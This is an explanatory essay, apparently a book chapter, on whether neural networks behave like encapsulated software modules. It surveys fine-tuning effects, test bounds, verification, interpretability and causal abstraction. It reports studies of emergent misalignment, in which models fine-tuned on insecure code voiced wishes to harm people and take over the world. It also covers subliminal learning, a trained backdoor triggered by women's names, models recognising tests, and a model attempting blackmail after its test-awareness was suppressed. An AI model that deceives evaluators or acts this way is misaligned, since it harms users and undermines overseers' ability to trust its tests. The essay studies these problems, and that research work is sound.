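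Networks can also fail because they learn a shortcut. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious moles with surgical ink, and a network trained on such photographs may use the ink to predict cancer. Any network that scores well would tend to use the same shortcut, because the ink does improve predictions on that data. With underspecification, some of the equally good models would work in the new setting, but developers can't tell which from the test. They can add tests for the properties they care about, such as accuracy with a new camera, and choose a model that passes. A follow-up paper, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), also proposes training as many distinct models as the data allow, since a large number shows that the solution is far from unique. Both remedies help, but developers still have to think of the relevant property before they can test for it.

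### Training on bad code

The strongest evidence that changes to a network do not stay local comes from *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They might do this to teach a general language model the style of one company's code, hoping that its answers about history or medicine stay the same.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it said that it was willing to harm people and that it wanted to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. As controls, they fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested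 for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither control produced the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it, even when the code is insecure.

How often the model gave malicious answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions the original researchers selected after seeing the results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though 6 per cent would still be alarming in a product.

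Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Retraining on harmless examples also had effects beyond the subject of those examples. About 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, and harmless examples worked even when they had nothing to do with ethics or safety.

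The effect is far from universal, however. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with up to 671 billion weights, on either secure or insecure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The largest model completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. They found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, both very large, showed it in both of their training runs.

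They also found that the misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 per cent of the task after 8 of 40 training steps, and its answers on other subjects were still normal. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, developers could have stopped training early enough to avoid it and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. This makes the problem more manageable than it first seemed, but Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping points by testing for misalignment every few steps. A developer who wanted only to change how a model writes Python would have had no obvious reason to run such tests. Engineers who edit the inside of a well-encapsulated module don't have to check the rest of the program for unrelated changes in behaviour.

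Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data is not deliberately bad. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry questions from an online forum and fine-tuned models on either the answer with the most votes or the one with the fewest. Both sets of answers made the models more misaligned, and the unpopular ones did so more. Wang and colleagues, however, had found that human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. So it is still unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning causes misalignment.

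In both studies, looking inside the models provided information that developers would miss if they treated the inside as irrelevant. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern of activations they associated with toxic characters sometimes revealed the misalignment before it appeared in sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before the fine-tuning to predict how the model would do on individual questions afterwards, and accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation.

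### A preference hidden in numbers

A careful engineer might notice insecure code in fine-tuning examples, but reading the examples doesn't help with *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data that seem unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on the data picks up the trait.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with several models, including the open-weight language model Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed the teacher model to love a certain animal or person and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model that had not received the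 instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They also fine-tuned a control copy on numbers from a teacher with no such preference. When asked about politicians, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 per cent. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

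The numbers in this experiment met every requirement. Engineers who received such data from another team could check the format, search for forbidden words and find nothing wrong. Whether the trait passes also depends on the internals of the receiving model. In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models that developers had derived from the same base model, but not between models derived from different ones. Data that are harmless to one receiving model may therefore change another that does the same job equally well.

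This result also has limits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, a model of similar size. Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows, using 30 favourite colours, that a student can pick up a preference for another colour more strongly than one for its teacher's favourite.

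Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. Preferences passed best when this set was of medium size and stopped passing when the researchers trained all the weights. Changing the system prompt could also make the preference disappear. One set of Qwen students, fine-tuned under a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of their answers about favourite animals under that prompt, but in about 1 per cent under Qwen's usual prompt.

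Newer experiments show that this channel can transmit a skill as well as a preference for an animal, although it may be too fragile to matter much in practice. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated requests, after removing any that mentioned spelling or counting. The students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. These experiments also used LoRA, so they don't contradict the claim that the effect disappears when developers train all the weights.

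### What a clean test record guarantees

Without a specification for every permitted input, engineers can still ask how often a module fails. If it fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A module that passes 3,000 tests without a failure has, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, there would be a more than 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in those tests.

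Drug researchers use the same rule. The study plan in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* called for 1,250 patients, because if none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a group that size, so they added a control group.

The bound is useful, but it is much weaker than a contract. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million, testers would need 3 million tests without a failure. Small failure rates also add up when a program uses a module repeatedly. If a module fails once in 1,000 calls and the failures are independent, a program that calls it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. A correct sorting routine adds no such risk, however many times it runs. Someone who wants the module to fail can also search for a bad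 input, and the average failure rate on ordinary inputs is little guide to whether they will find one.

The calculation also assumes that use resembles testing. Suppose 1 per cent of real cases are of a kind the tests never include, and the module always fails on them. After 3,000 successful tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000, but the actual failure rate is at least ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind lowers the bound without changing the actual rate.

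### Models that recognise tests

This assumption is less safe if a module behaves differently during testing. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and reduce their emissions during it. Regulators could have repeated the test any number of times without learning anything about the cars' emissions on the road.

Nobody has to program such a rule into a network. Some language models now write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. A model could also respond to a difference between tests and ordinary use without mentioning it or intending to deceive anyone. The students that mentioned wolves under one system prompt and hardly ever under another had no plan to hide their preference, but a tester who used only the second prompt would have missed it.

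Dubiński and colleagues built a clearer example, a backdoor, in which a particular detail of the input triggers different behaviour. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student only on number sequences from this teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and on none of those with a man's name or no name. Someone who tested the student with 30,000 prompts about men would calculate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which would be correct for prompts about men but not for prompts with a woman's name.

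Developers can reduce the gap by drawing tests at random from real requests, which leaves fewer differences between tests and real use for a model to detect. They can also keep monitoring a model after release. Neither method covers situations that have not arisen yet, and some failures are too serious to discover only after they happen.

### What verification can prove

Formal verification proves something about every input in a given range instead of sampling. The simplest method computes the range of possible values for each unit in turn. Before training, the small steering network from the beginning received a grass patch of size 1.0 and a lane offset of 0.5, and its output of 0.8 meant a right turn. Suppose each input may vary by up to 0.1, so the grass size lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the lane offset between 0.4 and 0.6.

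- First middle unit: 0.5 × grass + 1.0 × lane lies between 0.85 and 1.15.
- Second middle unit: −1.0 × grass + 1.0 × lane lies between −0.7 and −0.3, which always becomes 0.
- Output: 0.8 × the first unit lies between 0.68 and 0.92.

The network therefore turns right for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range. No number of tests could establish that, and in this respect the proof is as good as the one for insertion sort.

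Proving what a network can output becomes harder for large networks. The ranges widen from layer to layer until they are too loose to prove anything. An exact calculation may have to consider whether each unit's sum is above or below zero, and every additional unit can double the number of combinations. Engineers have better methods than either extreme, but more precision still requires more computation.

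A deeper limitation is that people can only prove properties they can state precisely. Researchers usually prove *robustness*, which means that small changes to a given image do not change the answer. But if the network misreads a photograph of a stop sign, a robustness proof shows only that it also misreads every slightly altered version. Pomerleau's network could have been robust around every image in its training set and still have swerved at the bridge, because the view from the bridge was not a slightly altered version of any of them. To prove that the network would not swerve at a bridge, someone would have had to define in pixels which images show one. Nobody can write that definition, or a formula for what makes an answer malicious.

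Engineers can more easily specify what a network should do when its inputs are a few meaningful quantities. For a network that receives the distance and speed of another aircraft, they can write the rule "if the other aircraft is far away and moving slowly, do not advise a turn" and try to prove that the network follows it. For images and text, a stronger proof would probably have to build on an explanation of how the network works.

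### The case for use without understanding

Many people would say that this standard is too strict. People use microscopes without knowing optics, and few could prove that their microscope works for every permitted slide. Philosophers call one version of this reply *computational reliabilism*. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results, even if nobody knows how it works, as long as the system is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This fits well with Sullivan's argument that a network's opacity does not by itself prevent scientists from learning from it.

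Reliabilism seems right about when a person may reasonably believe a result. But it does not make a network an encapsulated module, and it leaves open how to establish that a system is reliable, and under what conditions. D'Amour's 50 networks were equally reliable on ordinary photographs, but some were much less reliable than others on pixelated ones. So anyone who claims that a network is reliable has to specify the conditions and provide evidence from those conditions.

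Medicine has the most experience of using things without knowing how they work, since doctors rely on trials when they prescribe drugs that nobody can explain. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases of a side effect does not show that a drug doesn't cause it. Researchers also have to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, how many patients took part and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect companies to use the 3/n rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no one saw in the trials. Regulators also collect reports of side effects after the drug goes on sale.

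The comparison with drugs supports using unexplained networks, provided that people test them as carefully as they test drugs. But test results are less reliable for networks in some ways. Patients take the same molecule that was tested in the trials, whereas developers often fine-tune a model after testing it, and the experiments with insecure code show why the earlier results may no longer apply. A network may also detect that it is being tested, which a molecule can't do. However, a network is easier to study than a patient, because developers can try inputs that would be unethical to try on people.

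Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend the use of opaque methods in one of the hardest cases, the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world to photograph black holes. Because it has only a few telescopes, its noisy data fit many very different images. To choose among them, astronomers need algorithms with additional assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. The work is slow. The first image, published in 2019, used data from 2017, and one published in 2024 used data from 2018. With more telescopes on the way, astronomers hope that machine learning will help them catch up.

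Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of such a method without explaining it, but only where other methods provide independent checks. In those cases they see little need to demand interpretable networks. They worry more about an older kind of software, the simulations of hot plasma that astronomers use to study the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Scientists do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail for this object, and some proposed networks would inherit the problem. As with Sculley's faulty thermometer, a network cannot be more trustworthy than the signals it depends on.

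Their condition is sensible, because independent methods are unlikely to share the quirks of a network's random seed or its hidden preference. But it is easiest to meet when astronomers need the network least. If they check every new image with the older methods, the network saves them no time on the backlog. If they check only a sample, they have to assume that the unchecked images resemble the checked ones, and they can use the 3/n rule to work out how large the sample must be.

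## Does training produce layers and modules like those of engineered software?

Even if a network is a poor module as a whole, it might still consist of good ones. If training divided the weights into parts with stable boundaries, researchers could study one part at a time, as engineers do with the Linux kernel. But it is hard to check a method for finding such parts on a system that nobody understands. In 2017, two researchers avoided this problem by trying standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip whose parts engineers already knew.

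### The Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor and wire. They had the simulated chip start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a neuroscientist would treat an animal's behaviour.

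Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, removing one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Fewer than 400 mattered for some games but not others, including some whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who found brain cells that mattered for only one behavior might be tempted to conclude that they were specialized for it.

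Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to small circuits that do things like adding two binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. Their other analyses were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct part in setting it. A program that sorted the transistors by their connections found several types, even though the chip has only one physical type. A statistical test of which regions influence which others got some answers right but missed others that any engineer would know.

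They could judge the methods because they knew what a good explanation of the processor looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that control, among other things, an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Engineers have a name for each module, know how its outputs depend on its inputs, and can think of several other ways to build it. So the chip has two of the marks of encapsulation, because each part has a specification and engineers could replace it. None of the analyses revealed this hierarchy of modules.

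Jonas and Kording accept that they would have learned more from the lesions if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game, which involves many operations at once. Still, they had complete data and could run any experiment they liked, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

### "Learning does not refactor"

Researchers now use much the same methods on neural networks. They record which inputs activate a unit, remove units and see what fails, and look for patterns across thousands of activations. In the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* (an LLM is a large language model), a neuroscientist argues that these methods need not fail on neural networks.

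According to the essay, the chip was a misleading stand-in for a brain because engineers had designed its levels to be independent. A stable interface separates each level from the next, so transistor designers and game programmers hardly think about each other's work, which is why it is pointless to look for Donkey Kong among the transistors. In the essay's account, a brain has no such interfaces. Development and learning change all of it gradually while it keeps working, without refactoring it, so nobody can redesign its visual system from scratch and plug it back in.

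Refactoring a program means reorganizing its code without changing what the program does. Gradient descent on the error alone doesn't reward similar changes to a network, since a better-organized network with the same outputs would have the same error. Developers often add a small penalty to the error, for example for large weights, which favors some networks over others that give the same outputs. But a penalty for large weights doesn't directly reward clear boundaries between parts.

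The author sees reason for optimism in this, and guesses that parts of a network tend to become linked to things in the world because training adjusts every part according to its effect on the final result. Neuroscientists have found cells in human brains that respond to Jennifer Aniston, and researchers have found units in neural networks that respond to recognisable things and have steered a network by changing those units' activity. The author acknowledges that people still understand processors much better than language models, and claims only that someone who started with no knowledge of either would find more recognisable things in the language model.

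Another, simpler reason is probably that a processor is a general-purpose machine, and the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, which is stored in memory. Jonas and Kording removed parts of the processor and left the program alone. In a neural network, the weights act as both processor and program, so removing some of them damages the program too.

A network can have recognisable units without having modules. If no interface separates its parts, a unit that responds to Jennifer Aniston may also serve several other functions.

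### Three features in two numbers

Units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. The most common explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which says that a network can represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has units. Under this hypothesis, the network represents each feature as a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across many units, instead of giving it a unit of its own.

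Suppose that a driving network has to keep track of grass, a lane line and a guardrail, but has only two units available. If we draw the two activations as a point on a sheet of paper, the three features can be three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart:

- Grass: (1, 0)
- Lane line: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Guardrail: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their arrows add up. A later unit can detect a feature by using that feature's two numbers as its weights, with negative sums again becoming zero. When only grass is in view, the activations are 1 and 0. The grass unit outputs 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The lane line unit gets 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0. The guardrail unit also outputs 0.

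| In view | Activations | Grass reading | Lane line reading | Guardrail reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane line | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guardrail | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass and lane line | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can represent three features as long as only one is present at a time. When two are present, the readings are too weak, and when all three are present, the readings vanish. This scheme would work poorly for driving, because a road usually has more than one of these features in view. It suits language better, because most topics are absent from most sentences.

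In this example, neither unit is a module. The first unit responds to all three features, and its value is −0.5 for either a lane line or a guardrail. If an engineer removes the second unit, the network can still detect grass but can no longer tell a lane line from a guardrail. This is the opposite of information hiding, because the representation of the lane line is spread over both units, and both also help to represent something else.

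A direction is more like a variable than a module, because we can learn from it where the network keeps a piece of information, but not which weights compute or use that information.

### How sparse autoencoders look for features

If features are directions, researchers have to find them without a list of what to look for, and many combinations of features can fit the same activations. In the example, the activations (1, 0) could mean grass at strength 1, or grass at strength 2 with a lane line and a guardrail at strength 1 each, because the lane line and guardrail arrows together cancel the extra grass. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that selects among these combinations by favoring those with few active features.

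Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the details of a typical case, using Google's open-weight language model Gemma-2-2B:

1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, here 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives a list x of 2,304 numbers.
2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list z of 73,728 numbers, one for each candidate feature. Most of them are zero. In one setting, about 160 are not.
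3. The second half, the decoder, has a direction for each candidate feature. It multiplies each direction by the corresponding number in z and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.
4. Training adjusts both halves to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the numbers in z, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much sparsity matters. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly instead.
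5. Somebody, often another language model, reads the passages that activate a candidate feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.

Both readings of (1, 0) reconstruct it perfectly, so only the second term differs between them. If λ is 0.1, that term is 0.1 for grass alone and 0.4 for the three-feature reading, so training favours grass alone.

The first results were encouraging. Researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal language in small models, then applied the method to large commercial models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Results from more recent tests have been less favorable.

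Korznikov and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with a known answer. They generated 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, combined about 20 at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on the results. When all the directions were equally common, one type recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, with one finding only 3. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real text, the best type recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones. Yet all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data in this second test, which many researchers would have taken as a sign of success.

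Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with handicapped ones, in which some parts stayed at or near random values during training. The handicapped versions scored 0.87 for how well their features could be described, against 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit what the model knows, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders can also score surprisingly well for interpretability when the language model itself has random weights and has learned nothing. High scores may therefore partly reflect patterns in the text itself.

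These comparisons show that the usual scores are poor evidence, but not that the features are meaningless. In one of the handicapped versions, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The features an autoencoder finds also depend heavily on its starting weights and settings, as other researchers had already reported, and this is a more awkward problem for anyone looking for modules. If two runs divide the same network into different features, at least one has not found the network's own divisions, assuming the network has any.

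### Clusters in the wiring

Researchers can also look for modules without interpreting any unit, by checking whether the units form groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the link between two units. A program then divided the units into 12 groups. For each group, it calculated the share of the units' total link strength that came from links to other groups, and added up the shares. A low sum means that the network is strongly clustered.

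Suppose that units A and B feed units C and D. The links A–C and B–D have strength 3, and the links A–D and B–C have strength 1. If we group A with C and B with D, the links between the groups have a total strength of 2. Each unit's links add up to 4, so each group's total is 8, and the share that leaves the group is 2/8. The score is the sum of the two shares, 0.5. If we group A with D and B with C instead, each share is 6/8 and the score is 1.5. The first division is better because its score is lower.

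Almost any network will show some clustering by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network's clustering with that of many copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. All six large image-recognition networks they tested were more clustered, typically exceeding 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed. Most of those trained on a standard set of small colour photographs were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, unless the researchers had randomly switched off units during training and afterwards deleted the weakest connections.

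In their most direct test, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. It would make sense to process each half separately and combine the results at the end. Comparison networks had to name a digit that appeared in both halves. The adding networks were more clustered than the comparison networks when each network was measured against shuffled versions of itself, but not in absolute terms.

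Training often produces clusters that nobody specified, but they may not be modules in a programmer's sense. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that "modularity" means different things in the study of graphs and in engineering. The score of Filan and colleagues depends only on the weights, so it doesn't show what a group does or whether the rest of the network could still work if another group replaced it. Even two programs that communicate through a single narrow channel can have tangled responsibilities.

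### Paying for tidiness

Developers can change training to reward clear boundaries. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages training from spreading one concept over many units.

Gao and colleagues trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left only about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Parts called *attention heads* carry information from one token to another.

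They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, which suggests that the model had no other good way to do it.

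In one task, the model uses a circuit of 9 connections to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one unit is active after any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark comes next.

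This circuit is about as close as anyone has come to finding a module that a programmer might have written, but it still isn't isolated. Its four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the quotation task uses only 9 of them. Studying this circuit alone doesn't show what the other 32 are for, or what else would change if someone edited it. A circuit in another model, which determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list, is even less isolated, with 283 connections for six parts.

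Gao and colleagues understood the bracket circuit well enough to construct inputs that made it fail. They found that the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over the whole text so far. The model should therefore close too few brackets when a nested list is very long, and it did. More surprisingly, ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

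*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the claim that weight-sparse models are easier to interpret. It reports that many of their non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model used for comparison. It also notes that a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that models like theirs will ever match the best ones. On harder tasks, they still found concepts spread over several units that also did other work. They have begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, so that people can study the imitation instead, but so far only with small models. Their results suggest that a network can have fairly tidy parts if developers train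 for them, and that ordinary training produces something much more tangled.

### A shared space for words

The best evidence for something like an interface in a large commercial model comes from Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they argue that Claude models keep a small set of concepts in a common format that many parts of the model can use. They borrow the term "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether the models experience anything.

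They find this format with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the activations in the last layer, for the current token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J. The model already contains another table, W, which turns the activations of the last layer into a score for every word it could produce. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens calculates

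scores = W × J × h,

where h is the list of activations at the layer in question. The highest-scoring words are those that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. The calculation also gives a direction for each word, so researchers can add a word to the activations, remove it or swap it for another.

Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens halfway through the calculation. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

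A further experiment tested whether different parts of the model use the same format. The researchers took prompts asking for the capital, language or continent of France and made the same swap to China in each. If later parts of the model all read the country from the same place, the model should give the right answer for China each time, and in this example it did. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

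The shared format carries only a small part of what the model represents. It holds about 25 words at a time and accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Much of the model's work doesn't depend on it. Given a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author in that language, the model named García Márquez. When Spanish was swapped for French in the shared format, it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model also tracks the length of its lines so it can break them in the right place. The length doesn't appear in the lens while the model is writing, but it does when someone asks how long a line is.

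Behaviour that matters for safety can also depend on the shared format. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail test that Salvaggio criticised, and found words such as "fake" and "fictional" with the lens. When they removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change and in 13 of 180 afterwards.

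These results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, whose weights it withholds, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments. They can use the lens on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* is an attempt to reproduce a small example on one, but such work does little to test the figures for Claude. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings.

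### Is the shared format an interface?

Other parts of the model seem to rely on the shared format. When a researcher inserts "China", they use it much as they would if it had come from an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the next layer's weights amplify a typical word direction in the middle of the model about ten times as much as a random direction. A small group of attention heads seems to specialise in passing such words between tokens. When the researchers disabled 1 per cent of the heads, chosen for this role, the model's success at reporting a word they had inserted into its activations fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the success rate.

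But the shared format hides nothing. Every layer reads the whole residual stream, including the 90 per cent or more that lies outside that format, and later layers can come to depend on any of it during training. The tables in the flowchart version of Parnas's index program were likewise a common format open to every module.

Programmers accept the extra work of hiding information because different people revise different parts of a program at different times. Gradient descent adjusts all the parts together. If an early layer starts to represent "spider" slightly differently, the same process can adjust every later layer that uses it, so training never produces the kind of mismatch that Parnas saw at Philips. Training may well produce a common format, because it is useful for one part to write a result that many others can read. But there is no similar benefit in preventing those parts from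 reading everything else.

The format also lacks a contract, since nobody specified in advance which concepts it would include or what effect each direction would be guaranteed to have. Researchers learn what it does by experiment, one swap at a time. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of clearly encapsulated modules. Their swaps replace a value that one part of the model passes to others. To show that the parts are modules, someone would have to replace the part that produced the value, leave the other weights unchanged, and find that everything else still worked.

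## When is a simpler description of a network a true account of what it computes?

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a language model, which changed its answer about the animal's legs. This supports a simple account in which the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. If a network's weights are implementation details beneath a higher-level description, as the code of a sort function is, some account of this kind must be true of the network. Researchers then need to distinguish a true account from one that only matches the network's outputs. The leading formal test is *causal abstraction*, which requires the simpler model to match the detailed one under interventions as well as in its outputs.

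### Two models and a map

Most researchers start from the definition in Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Atticus Geiger and several groups of colleagues have since adapted it to neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues want a test that separates a faithful account of a network's algorithmic level, in Marr's sense, from a "just-so" story unconnected to its internal workings.

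The test compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value from other variables. The low-level model is the network itself, with activations as its variables and rules given by the weights. The high-level model is the algorithm that researchers think the network may implement, and it usually has only a few variables. An *alignment map* pairs each variable of the algorithm with the activations that correspond to it.

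An *intervention* sets a variable to a value that the experimenter chooses, whatever its own rule would have given, and lets the rest of the calculation continue. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(run L with i) = run H with ω(i), for every permitted intervention i.

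Hoare's condition for programs has the same form, but causal abstraction also requires the two descriptions to agree after someone directly changes an internal value.

The equation does not specify which part of the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Beckers and Halpern therefore also defined a stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units in the network and no two groups overlap.

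### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. Call them a, b and c. A person would probably add the first two and then add the third, so the researchers' hypothesis is that the network calculates S = a + b and then S + c. They also have to guess where in the network S might be. They then test the guess as follows:

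1. Run the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at the chosen location. If the guess is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run it on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3). The normal output is 6.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the activations at that location with the ones from the source. Leave everything else alone.
4. Do the same to the algorithm. With S = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, it gives 12.

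This is an *interchange intervention*. If the network also outputs 12, it has behaved as the hypothesis predicts. If it still outputs 6, the location has no influence on the answer, at least for this pair.

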